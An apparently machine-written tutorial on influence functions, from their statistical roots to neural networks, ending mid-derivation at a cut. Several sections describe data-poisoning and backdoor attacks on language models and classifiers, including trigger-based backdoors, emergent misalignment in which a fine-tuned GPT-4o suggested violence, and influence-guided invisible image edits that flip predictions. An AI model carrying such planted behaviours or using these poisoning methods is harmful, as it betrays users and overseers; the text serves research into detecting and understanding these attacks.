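# Influence functions: tracing model behaviour to training examples, and proving how a change in training alters an attack

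## Training data, model behaviour and poisoned examples

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples had counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to find observations that strongly affect an average or a fitted line. Machine-learning researchers adopted them after *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to compute them for neural networks. Researchers now use them to trace a model's behaviour to its training data and to reason about attacks in which someone tampers with that data.

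### A ball in a valley

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple classifier of handwritten digits may have a few thousand parameters, while large language models have billions. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the text in the example, which is about 0.01 when the probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over all the examples, called the training loss, small.

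The training loss is like a landscape in which each position is one setting of the parameters and the height is the loss at that setting. The trained model is a ball at rest in a long valley with steep sides and an almost flat floor.

The gradient is the slope of the loss, with one number for each parameter. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which lowers the loss, until the average gradient over the training examples is zero. Most examples still have nonzero gradients at that point, but these cancel out. If one of these examples is removed or counted twice, the gradients no longer cancel, and training moves the parameters to a new point where they do.

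How far the ball rolls depends on the curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the ball moves. The Hessian (H) is the matrix of these curvatures, which are the second derivatives of the training loss. Suppose the height near the bottom is ½(100x² + y²), with x running across the valley and y along it. The curvature is then 100 across and 1 along. If extra weight on one example tilts the ground by 0.1 in both directions, the ball stops where the valley's own slope cancels the tilt. That point is 0.001 across and 0.1 along, so the ball moves a hundred times farther in the flatter direction.

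The influence formula calculates how far the parameters move by dividing a training example's push on them by the curvature of the loss, for all the parameters at once. Koh and Liang describe the curvature as the "resistance" of the other training points. Where the loss surface is flat, the parameters can move a long way without much raising the loss on any of those points.

Regularisation adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss, most often a constant times the sum of their squares. In the loss landscape, this penalty is a shallow round bowl added to the whole surface, lowest where all the parameters are zero. The bowl has little effect on the steep sides of the valley, but it can determine where the ball comes to rest along the floor, where the data barely constrain its position. Researchers also add a small constant, called damping, to the Hessian's diagonal so that the matrix can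 be inverted. Koh and Liang note that this amounts to adding the same kind of penalty.

A real network's parameters can move in a great many directions, and training usually stops before they settle. One small network that Koh and Liang trained had not settled after 500,000 steps.

### What if the example had been absent?

To explain why a model made a certain prediction, Koh and Liang ask what the model would do if a given training example had been absent or slightly different. One can also ask what it would do if the example had counted twice. Answering these questions requires a behaviour measure (A), a number that measures the behaviour in question, such as the log-probability of a given reply.

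The influence of an example is the estimated change in A per unit of extra weight on that example. A positive value means that the example increases the behaviour, a negative value means that it reduces it, and the absolute value gives the strength of the effect. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) interpret scores the same way in *A Survey of Data Attribution*. Signs differ between papers, however. Koh and Liang's formula gives the effect on the loss at a test point, so a training image that helps the model gets a negative score. An "example" can be a single document or image, but Deng and colleagues also list methods that score single tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) and others that score whole groups or domains of data.

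The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a model is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without that example and comparing the results. Koh and Liang call this "prohibitively slow". When they checked their influence estimates on a digit-recognition network, they had to retrain it repeatedly, so they cut it down to 2,616 parameters and used a tenth of the images.

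Measuring the effect of each training example by retraining the model is impractical for language models. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 939,343 examples for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller body of data. If one run took an hour, a run for each example would take 107 years. Testing every pair of examples would take some 440 billion runs. Even one run per example would not be enough, because chance in training can produce different models from identical data, and the effect of a single example may be smaller than that difference. Influence functions avoid the retraining by using the gradients and curvature of the existing model, though these also take a lot of computation for a large network.

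### From the jackknife to neural networks

The practice of leaving out one observation at a time predates machine learning. In 1949 Maurice Quenouille introduced a procedure that John Tukey later named the jackknife. The statistician drops each observation in turn, recomputes the estimate from the rest, and uses the results to judge how biased or variable the estimate is. Louis Jaeckel's "infinitesimal jackknife" of 1972, which Koh and Liang count among the forerunners of their method, slightly changes an observation's weight instead of deleting it. The effect of that change can be calculated with a derivative, which avoids the new fit that each deletion requires.

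Hampel (1974) used that derivative for another purpose, robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain reliable when some of the data are bad. Hampel treated an estimator as a function of the whole distribution of the data. The influence curve shows how fast the estimate moves when a trace of contamination is added at each possible value.

The numbers 1, 4, 5, 7 and 8 have a mean and median of 5. Adding a sixth value of 1,000 raises the mean to about 171 but the median only to 6. As the added value gets larger, the influence curve of the mean grows without limit, while that of the median stays bounded. Hampel was concerned with gross errors and doubtful models rather than deliberate sabotage, but poisoned training data raises the same question of how much damage one bad data point can do.

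In regression, the focus shifted to individual observations. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much each data point affects a least-squares fit. This measure, now called Cook's distance, is large for a point far from the fitted line, and larger still if its predictor values are also unusual. Cook and Weisberg, in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, warned that a fitted model may reflect the oddities of a few cases more than the overall relationship between the variables.

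The two lines of work were not fully compatible. Cook (1986) thought the influence curve might be "more of a hindrance than a help" for finding influential cases, because it depends on the true distribution behind the data, which nobody knows. The machine-learning version avoids this problem because it changes the weight of an example in an actual dataset and doesn't need the true distribution.

In 2017, Koh and Liang mostly added scale. One of the classic studies they cite has 24 observations and 10 parameters, while their own digit classifier had 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. They removed 500 of those images one at a time, retrained after each removal, and found that the change in loss closely matched the estimate. However, the classifier was a logistic regression, whose loss function is smooth and convex, so this was about as easy a test as the method could get.

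### Poison, triggers and backdoors

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training examples to make the trained model behave as an attacker wishes. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Some attacks make a model worse at everything, while others target particular inputs. Influence functions can be used to design targeted attacks. Koh and Liang used them to work out which invisible changes to a training image would do the most harm to a chosen test image. Their classifier of dogs and fish got 591 of 600 test images right, and they retrained only its top layer. For 335 of those 591 images, altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip the prediction.

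A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The first backdoor poisoning attack, which NIST dates to 2017, used a small patch in the corner of an image as the trigger. The attackers added the patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class.

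Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a harmless version for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained a model to write English as usual but switch to German after a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour, which here is switching to German. A model that always wrote German would score 100% without having a backdoor, so they also measured how often the model stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it did so after a phrase that resembled the trigger.

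In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough for every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Emergent misalignment is a broad turn towards harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began, among other things, to suggest violence as a way to make quick money. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) count a case as emergent misalignment only if both the prompts and the harmful content fall outside the fine-tuning task and the model has not simply become less capable.

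This can happen without an attacker or a trigger, and researchers still disagree about why. But to anyone who has the training data, the problem looks much like poisoning, because a few thousand examples have changed the model in a way that their content does not suggest.

### Measuring and arguing

The most common use of influence is measurement. A researcher scores every training example for its influence on a model's behaviour and looks at the highest-scoring ones. Koh and Liang tried this on a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. They had removed 20 children from the training data, so that three of the four who remained were readmitted, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. The model's coefficients were little help in finding the cause, since 14 other features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child.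 The influence scores made the cause clear, because for a child the model got wrong, those four training cases were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential examples.

Reddy and colleagues tried something similar for emergent misalignment, using a simplified score that compares gradients and leaves out the Hessian. They took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and compared their gradients with those of harmful answers from a model fine-tuned on the insecure set. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, where chance would give 50%. A ranking with many mistakes can still be useful, and researchers can test this directly by removing the top-ranked examples, retraining once and checking how the model's behaviour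 changes.

The same formula can also be used to argue how an intervention changes A, without scoring any examples. An intervention is a deliberate change to training, such as adding clean data, reweighting examples or regularising more strongly. The argument uses premises about the gradients and the Hessian to derive which way A must move. For instance, if extra weight on clean examples always pushes against the planted behaviour, then more clean data must weaken the backdoor. This use of influence is far more ambitious than scoring, because a good argument would cover every model that meets its premises, including models that nobody has trained yet. It is also more fragile, because one wrong sign invalidates the argument and the formula is exact only for very small changes around one particular trained model.

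Clean data can weaken an attack or strengthen it. In most of the experiments by Souly and colleagues, mixing more clean text with a fixed number of poisoned documents made little difference to the attack, while further training on clean text alone, after the poisoning, slowly weakened the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data made a planted behaviour appear. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and training on them alone had no visible effect. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

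Adding clean data has variously left a backdoor unchanged, weakened it and made it start working. Anyone who argues from influence has to find the premises that separate these cases. The formula they have to use describes the effect of giving an example slightly more weight, but in the last case the clean lists outnumbered the poisoned ones by twenty to one.

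## Deriving the influence of one training example

Take a model with n training examples, and let ℓ(z, θ) be its loss on example z when its parameters are θ. Training minimises the average loss R(θ) over all n examples and ends at the parameters θ₀. To find the influence of z, give it a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

R(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ)

instead. The minimum then shifts from θ₀ to a new point, θ(ε). The influence of z is the rate at which the behaviour measure A changes as ε moves away from zero.

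### From extra weight to a change in behaviour

At the new minimum, the weighted loss has no slope in any direction:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

This equation is exact but hard to solve, because both gradients depend on the unknown point θ(ε). When ε is small, however, the new minimum lies close to the old one, and over a short distance a gradient changes by roughly the curvature times the distance. Write Δ for the move from θ₀ to θ(ε). The first gradient is then about ∇R(θ₀) + HΔ, where H is the Hessian at θ₀, and ∇R(θ₀) is zero because θ₀ was a minimum. The second gradient also changes a little between the two points, but ε multiplies that change, and the product of two small quantities is small enough to drop. This leaves

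HΔ + ε ∇ℓ(z) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

with the gradient of ℓ now taken at θ₀. The ball in the valley obeyed the same equation: its tilt was ε ∇ℓ(z), and dividing the tilt by the curvature in each direction gave the distance it rolled.

The chain rule turns this move into a change in behaviour. A small move Δ changes A by ∇AᵀΔ, which multiplies each parameter's move by A's sensitivity to that parameter and adds up the results. Dividing by ε gives the formula:

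influence of z on A = −∇Aᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write it in the same way.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) describes how the example's loss changes with the parameters. It is close to zero when the model already predicts the example with near certainty, so such an example has little influence even if its content is highly relevant. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a change in the parameters, which is small in directions that would sharply raise the loss on the other examples and large in directions that would barely affect it. The gradient ∇A then converts the parameter change into a change in the behaviour A. An example can change the parameters a lot and still have no influence on A, if A doesn't depend on the parameters that changed. The minus sign is needed because training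 moves the parameters against the gradient.

Many papers omit the minus sign. If A is the log-probability of a reply, then A is minus the loss on that reply, and the two minus signs cancel. The influence is then positive when the loss gradients of the training example and the reply point in the same direction, after correcting for curvature. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression in *Under the Influence* by asking how much the loss on the reply would rise if z were left out of the training set.

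Koh and Liang checked that the formula needs both the factor that depends on the training loss and the inverse Hessian. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then recomputed the scores, leaving out each part in turn. Without the training-loss factor, many images that should have had almost no influence got high scores. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images have some overlap. In fact, many of the harmful images were 7s that looked very different from the test image.

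The derivation makes strong assumptions. The point θ₀ must be a true minimum, and the loss must be smooth and curve upwards in every direction, since otherwise H may have no inverse. If H has an inverse, the implicit function theorem guarantees exactly one minimum near θ₀ for each small ε, so θ(ε) is well defined. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out that this makes influence local to the chosen θ₀, and a model that had reached a different minimum could give different scores. Neural networks usually violate these assumptions, which changes what the formula measures.

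### Flat directions count for more

For a model with many parameters, H⁻¹ is hard to picture. But the Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the curvatures act independently. The curvature along each eigenvector is its eigenvalue, λ. In the example of the valley, the eigenvectors run across and along it, and the eigenvalues are 100 and 1. If aⱼ and gⱼ are the components of ∇A and ∇ℓ(z) along eigenvector j, the formula becomes

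influence = −Σⱼ aⱼgⱼ / λⱼ.

So the influence is an ordinary comparison of two gradients, direction by direction, except that each direction counts in inverse proportion to its curvature.

Accounting for curvature can reverse the sign of the influence. Suppose that ∇A is 10 across the valley and −1 along it, that the example's gradient is 1 in both directions, and that the curvatures are 100 and 1. A plain comparison of gradients gives −(10 − 1) = −9, so the example seems to suppress the behaviour. Dividing by the curvatures gives −(10/100 − 1/1) = +0.9, so the example promotes it. The steep direction dominates the plain comparison even though the parameters hardly move that way. Scores that leave out the Hessian, like the one Reddy and colleagues used for insecure code, can have the wrong sign for this reason.

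Damping has a similar effect, because it adds the same constant to every eigenvalue. In this example, a damping of 1 raises the curvature of the steep direction only from 100 to 101 but doubles that of the flat one, and the influence falls from 0.9 to 0.4. At a damping of 10 the influence is zero, and beyond that it is negative. Nobody would choose such a large value for this valley, but some directions in a real network have curvature far below any practical damping constant.

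Steep directions are steep because many training examples have large gradients along them, so one more example has little effect there. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) notes that the inverse Hessian suppresses the most common directions of variation, whereas principal component analysis, a standard method of simplifying data, keeps them. The paper speculates that in a language model the steep directions might correspond to sentence structure and general coherence, and the flat ones to more specific information. If so, this would explain why dividing by the curvature helps to find the examples from which a model learned something specific.

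Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that the flat directions matter for accuracy. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, they trained small networks to classify images of digits and clothing. They computed influence using only the directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold, and compared the predictions with the results of retraining on random halves of the data. The predictions became more accurate as they lowered the threshold to include flatter directions.

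The drawback is noise, because any error in estimating a gradient also gets divided by the curvature. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) shows that the variance of the result grows as 1/λ², where λ is the curvature, so a direction with a hundredth of the curvature has ten thousand times the variance. The low-curvature directions, which carry much of the information, are therefore the hardest to measure.

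### Removing an example

Setting ε to −1/n cancels the example's share of the average loss, which is the same as removing the example. The predicted change in A is therefore minus the influence divided by n. Counting the example twice corresponds to ε = +1/n, and the formula predicts a change of the same size with the opposite sign.

We can check how accurate this prediction is on a very small model. The training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the only parameter is an estimate θ, and the loss on each number z is (θ − z)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, which is 4. The gradients there are 2(4 − z), or 6, 4, 2 and −12, which add up to zero because the average loss is at its minimum. The Hessian is 2, so if A is the estimate itself, dividing each gradient by −2 gives influences of −3, −2, −1 and +6.

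Multiplying the influence of the 10 by −1/4 gives the predicted effect of removing it, which is a fall of 1.5 in the estimate. The mean of the remaining values, 1, 2 and 3, is 2, so the estimate actually falls by 2, from 4 to 2. The formula gives the right direction but underestimates the size of the change by a quarter.

The formula's prediction is a quarter too small because it divides by the Hessian, which includes the curvature of all four examples, even the one being removed. Without the 10, the total curvature is only three quarters as large, so the estimate moves farther. Dividing −1.5 by 1 − 1/4 gives the exact answer, −2. When an example is counted twice, the formula overestimates the change instead. Adding a second 10 raises the mean by 1.2, but the formula predicts 1.5.

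Statisticians call this quarter the example's leverage, which is how much the model's prediction for an example moves when that example's observed value rises by one. If the 10 were an 11, the mean would rise by 0.25. In linear regression, leverage depends only on the predictor values, lies between 0 and 1, and is high for observations with unusual predictors. Dividing the influence estimate by one minus the leverage gives the exact effect of removing any one observation from a least-squares fit.

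The leverages in such a fit add up to the number of parameters, so their average is the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. With 10 parameters and 24 observations, the average is 0.42, and removing an observation with that leverage moves the fit 1.7 times as far as influence predicts. With 10 parameters and a million observations, the correction is negligible. The size of the correction depends on the number of parameters per example, which is a concern for large networks.

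Outside least squares, the closest equivalent is a single Newton step that uses the Hessian of the remaining examples instead of the full one. It is exact for squared loss and usually very accurate for logistic regression, but each removal requires inverting a different Hessian. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) get most of the benefit with less computation by dividing each example's influence by one minus a generalised leverage. For logistic regression, this leverage also depends on how uncertain the prediction for that example is. They tested the method on classifiers of images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitting the model each time. Ordinary influence typically underestimated the effect of removal, while the rescaled version agreed closely with the refitted models. The two estimates agreed under strong regularisation,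 because most of the curvature then came from the penalty, which does not change when an example is removed.

In one test of a crude form of poisoning, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a wrongly labelled test image to the training set of a classifier of trucks and cars, then estimated how much removing it would change the prediction for that same image. Influence again tended to underestimate the effect. A poisoned example that resembles few others in the training data has high leverage, so someone who screens a dataset with ordinary influence scores may underestimate the effect of the examples they are looking for.

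In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) studied logistic regression on n random examples with d features. They proved that the typical error in estimating the effect of removing one example scales as d/n² for the Newton step and d^1.5/n² for influence functions, apart from logarithmic factors. The error for influence functions is therefore larger by a factor that grows as the square root of d. The result requires d to be much smaller than the square root of n, so it does not cover models with more parameters than examples.

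### Editing examples and combining them

Editing an example is the same as removing the old version and adding the new one. If z′ is the new version, the predicted change in A is the influence of z′ minus the influence of z, divided by n. In the four-number model, a 6 has an influence of +2, so changing the 10 to a 6 should move the estimate by (2 − 6)/4 = −1. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6 is 3, so this time the formula is exact, because there are still four numbers and the curvature hasn't changed. It is also exact for changing a label in any least-squares fit, because the Hessian depends only on the inputs.

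The edit doesn't have to be small, because the formula describes shifting an infinitesimal amount of weight from the old example to the new one. Koh and Liang noted that this makes the formula usable for text, where one can't change a word by an infinitesimal amount. If the edit is small, such as a slight change to an image's pixels, a further derivative shows which pixels matter most.

An example's original score therefore isn't enough to predict the effect of editing it, because the edited version has its own gradient. Luo and colleagues studied abstention, in which a language model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They took fine-tuning examples with strongly negative influence on abstention, kept the instructions, replaced the answers with abstentions and recomputed the scores. The scores became positive, and they shifted more than the scores of examples that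 had favoured abstention from the start.

For a group of examples, the formula adds up the individual influences. The ten examples with the highest scores are therefore also the group of ten with the largest predicted effect, so there is no need to search through all possible groups. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, 2018) gives explicit bounds on the error of this kind of approximation. Under mild conditions, the error in estimating cross-validation with k examples left out vanishes as the dataset grows, provided k stays fixed.

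The formula becomes inaccurate when the group is a large share of the data. For dropping both the 3 and the 10, it gives a change in the mean of −(6 − 1)/4 = −1.25, but the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −2.5. Correcting each example for its own leverage gives only −1.67, because dropping both removes half of the curvature and each correction accounts for only a quarter. A Newton step for the whole group gives the exact answer.

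The formula is less accurate when one adds a lot of data. If one adds eighty zeros to the four numbers, to match the ratio of clean to poisoned lists in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the mean falls from 4 to 0.19, but the formula predicts −76. The formula correctly predicts a decrease, but it extends the initial rate of change in a straight line, whereas the real mean levels off towards zero as more zeros are added.

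### The experiments of 2017

After the easy case of logistic regression, Koh and Liang tested the formula on a small convolutional network whose loss was not convex and whose training had not converged. The Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added a damping of 0.01. They picked a test image that the network got wrong, then removed the 100 most influential training images one at a time, training for another 30,000 steps after each removal. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

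That correlation is impressive for a model that broke the assumptions, but it measures something fairly narrow. Each retraining started from the existing parameters, so the network probably stayed in the same low-loss region, and retraining from scratch might have ended in a different one. Correlation also ignores scale, so predictions that were all exactly half the true size would still have had a correlation of 1.

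Koh and Liang also tested influence functions on a loss that isn't smooth. A support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, uses a loss made of two straight lines that meet at a kink. The second derivative is zero on both lines, so it doesn't reflect how close an example is to the kink, and the influence estimates came out far too large. Koh and Liang kept the trained classifier but rounded off the kink when computing influence. The correlation between the new estimates and the results of actual retraining was 0.95 for a very tight curve and 0.91 for a looser one. This smoothing is useful because many neural networks contain similar kinks.

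They also used influence to find wrong labels. They flipped a random 10% of the labels on 4,147 Enron training emails marked as spam or not spam. They then ranked the emails by self-influence, an example's influence on the model's fit to that same example, and simulated a person checking the list from the top and correcting errors. Over 40 repetitions with different labels flipped, this found the flipped labels faster than checking the emails in order of highest loss or at random. Self-influence is the sum of gⱼ²/λⱼ over all directions, which is never negative when the Hessian is positive definite. It is large for an email that the model fits badly and that few other emails resemble, while the loss reflects only how badly the model fits the email.

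The attack on the classifier of dogs and fish used the formula for small edits. For each test image, Koh and Liang computed which pixel changes in a training image would most increase the loss on the test image, changed the pixels slightly in that direction, retrained the top layer and repeated this up to 100 times. They kept every change too small to alter the stored 8-bit image. Altering one training image flipped the prediction for 57% of the 591 test images, altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. They also attacked 30 photographs of Koh's dog at once, and altering a single training image flipped the prediction for 16 of them.

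The alterations were too small to see, and changed an image's pixels by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In the features that the network passed to its top layer, the change was about as large as that average distance, so a defender who inspected the features might have detected it. The attack pushed the training images in directions in which the data varied little, which are the flat directions of the loss. Ambiguous images were the best ones to alter because the model fitted them badly and their gradients were large. To attack the photographs of the dog, Koh and Liang altered an image that showed both a dog and a fish, the training image about which the model was least confident.

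## What influence measures in a neural network

The derivation of the influence formula assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, that training reaches it, that the Hessian there has an inverse, that the change in an example's weight is tiny, and that training twice on the same data gives the same model. None of these assumptions holds for neural networks, so it isn't obvious what the formula measures in them.

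### How networks break the assumptions

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit its data in many ways. Its loss then has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on where it started. The influence formula can still apply. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) proved in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that it requires neither convexity nor a true minimum, as long as the Hessian has an inverse. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a new training run would end at the point the formula gives.

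Training rarely reaches a minimum anyway, because developers stop it early to save computation or to prevent overfitting.

The Hessian causes further problems, because in large networks most of its eigenvalues are near zero and some are negative. For a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, Schioppa and colleagues found a lowest eigenvalue of about −5, while the regularisation was around 0.0001. Damping would have to exceed 5 to make every curvature positive, and that much would outweigh the curvature in the flatter directions. With less damping, any directions whose curvature is still negative enter the formula with the wrong sign. If the ground tilts under a ball balanced on a hilltop, the ball rolls down the lower side, but the formula gives the new balance point, which is on the other side.

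Removing one example from a million is a tiny change, unlike removing a whole data source. In a network, later training steps can amplify even a tiny change. Training is also random, because developers usually choose the starting parameters and the order of the examples randomly.

### Large changes to convex models

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues tested what happens when only the assumption of a tiny change fails. They used logistic regression, which satisfies the other assumptions, on five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They chose most of the groups to move the model as much as possible, for example by collecting examples with similar features or high influence on the same test example.

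The predicted and actual effects of removing these groups had rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, which surprised the researchers. But the predicted sizes were often badly wrong, usually too small. As in the example with four numbers, a Newton step came much closer. Influence tends to overestimate the effect of adding a group, and Koh and colleagues suggested that this might make it useful for judging how vulnerable a dataset is to poisoning.

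The high correlations are an empirical finding about those datasets, and no theorem guarantees them. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which influence and the Newton step had opposite signs. For example, suppose that a group supplies 90% of the curvature along x and 10% of it along y, and that influence predicts that removing the group will change A by +1 through x and by −2 through y, or −1 in total. Removing the group leaves a tenth of the curvature along x, so the +1 becomes +10, and nine tenths along y, so the −2 becomes −2.2. For a squared loss and an A that is linear in the parameters, the true change is therefore +7.8, so influence predicts the wrong sign even though every gradient in the calculation is correct.

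Statisticians have worked out how large such errors can get. Giordano and colleagues considered any reweighting of a fixed dataset and let δ be the most that it changes the average gradient or the average Hessian, anywhere in the permitted range of parameters. If δ is small enough, the error in the estimated parameters is at most

2C²Kδ².

C is an upper limit on the size of the inverse Hessian, so it is large when the loss is nearly flat in some direction. K depends on C, the number of parameters, the size of the weights, and how quickly the Hessian varies with the parameters. The researchers stress that one can calculate these constants from the data at hand, without assuming anything about a wider population.

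Because the bound contains δ², halving the reweighting cuts the bound to a quarter. For a fixed number of removed examples with bounded gradients, the bound shrinks as 1/n². The error in the earlier example also shrinks with more data. Removing the 10 from 1, 2, 3 and 10 gave an error of 0.5 in the mean, but if the dataset contains each number ten times, removing a single 10 gives an error of 0.004. For logistic regression, Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that the Newton step's typical error grows roughly in proportion to the number of random examples removed.

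Flat directions are much more damaging. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2019) shows that the leading term of the error bound grows as the cube of C, so a tenfold drop in the lowest curvature can raise the bound a thousandfold. If a network has a perfectly flat direction, C is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. When the theorem does apply and A is linear in the parameters, one can convert the bound into a limit on the error in A. If the predicted change in A is larger than that limit, its sign must be correct.

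### The charge of fragility

By 2020 there was little evidence on deep networks beyond the small one Koh and Liang had tested. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested a range of deep networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* and reached a pessimistic conclusion.

The first experiments used networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements. The rank correlation between influence estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with regularisation and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Deeper networks also did worse, especially beyond five layers, and their loss surfaces had higher peak curvature. Since these networks used the exact Hessian, poor approximation of its inverse can't explain the decline.

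On larger image datasets, the accuracy of influence estimates also depended on which test image Basu and colleagues chose. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, even the leave-one-out results were noisy, so the researchers had no reliable standard to compare the estimates against.

For the iris networks, Basu and colleagues compared rankings for a single test flower and only the top sixth of the training flowers, at most 25, so a few swapped ranks could noticeably change the correlation. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined these experiments, starting with models that satisfy the convexity assumption, and questioned the metrics and procedures researchers use to validate influence.

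### Five steps from retraining to influence

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) accepted that influence often fails to match retraining, but argued that it accurately estimates a different quantity. To show this, they started from leave-one-out retraining and changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence formula.

Retraining normally starts from the original random parameters, while influence describes a small move away from the trained ones. If the loss is perfectly flat in some directions around its minimum, training from a different starting point can end at different parameters even if the loss function is unchanged. The warm-start gap is the difference between the results of retraining from the original starting point and continuing from the trained parameters.

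Damping then adds a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, which creates the proximity gap. The non-convergence gap arises because training stopped early. If someone removes an example and resumes training, much of the change in the model comes from the extra training. The influence formula leaves out the effect of this extra training, and Bae and colleagues argue that this makes it more informative about the example than retraining.

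They call these three differences gaps because each is between the answers to two different questions. The other two are errors. Linearisation error comes from extending the initial rate of change in a straight line, and solver error comes from approximating the inverse Hessian.

Bae and colleagues measured each difference by deleting 20 random training examples from a dataset, one at a time, and comparing the outputs of the resulting models. The table gives the average distances for a ResNet trained on handwritten digits and a small transformer (the type of network used for language models) trained on news text. Distances in different columns aren't comparable.

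| Difference | What changes at this step | ResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Start from the trained parameters | 4.4 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | Penalise moving away from them | 4.1 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | Hold the model to its current predictions | 4.9 | 61.7 |
| Linearisation error | Keep only the first-order effect | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | Approximate the inverse Hessian | 0.002 | 3.3 |

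For regularised logistic regression, all five differences were zero to three decimal places. For the ResNet, the two errors were at most about a thousandth the size of the gaps. The errors were more noticeable for the transformer, but together made up only about 5% of the total.

The sizes of the five differences depend on the training set-up. Stronger regularisation reduced all five, which agrees with the iris experiments. More damping reduced the two errors but widened the proximity gap. Wider networks had less linearisation error, although Basu and colleagues had found that width made influence a worse guide to retraining. Both findings can hold because linearisation error is a small part of the total. As Bae and colleagues removed more examples at once, linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap grew, so their reassuring results for single examples don't carry over to large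 interventions.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The quantity that influence does approximate is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θ₀ now stand for the parameters where training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum, and let fᵢ(θ) be the model's output on training example i. The PBRF gives, for each ε, the parameters that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ D(fᵢ(θ), fᵢ(θ₀)) + ε ℓ(z, θ) + (c/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²,

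where c is the damping. Bae and colleagues write the middle term with a minus sign because their ε reduces the weight of z.

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function rises above its tangent line. If L is the loss as a function of the output, the divergence between a new output y and the old output y₀ is

D(y, y₀) = L(y) − L(y₀) − L′(y₀)(y − y₀).

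For a squared loss (y − t)², where t is the correct answer, the Bregman term is (y − y₀)², where y₀ is the model's current prediction. This term does not depend on t. If the model predicts 3 where the label is 5, ordinary training would pull the prediction towards 5, but the Bregman term holds it at 3. For the usual losses, the term is equivalent to replacing every training label with the model's current prediction.

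When ε is zero, nothing favours any change, so θ₀ is a minimum of this new objective even if it wasn't a minimum of the training loss. The derivation of influence therefore applies again. For a small move Δ, the gradient of the first term is about GΔ, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of the Hessian that omits the curvature of the network's outputs and has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. The penalty contributes cΔ. Setting the total gradient to zero gives

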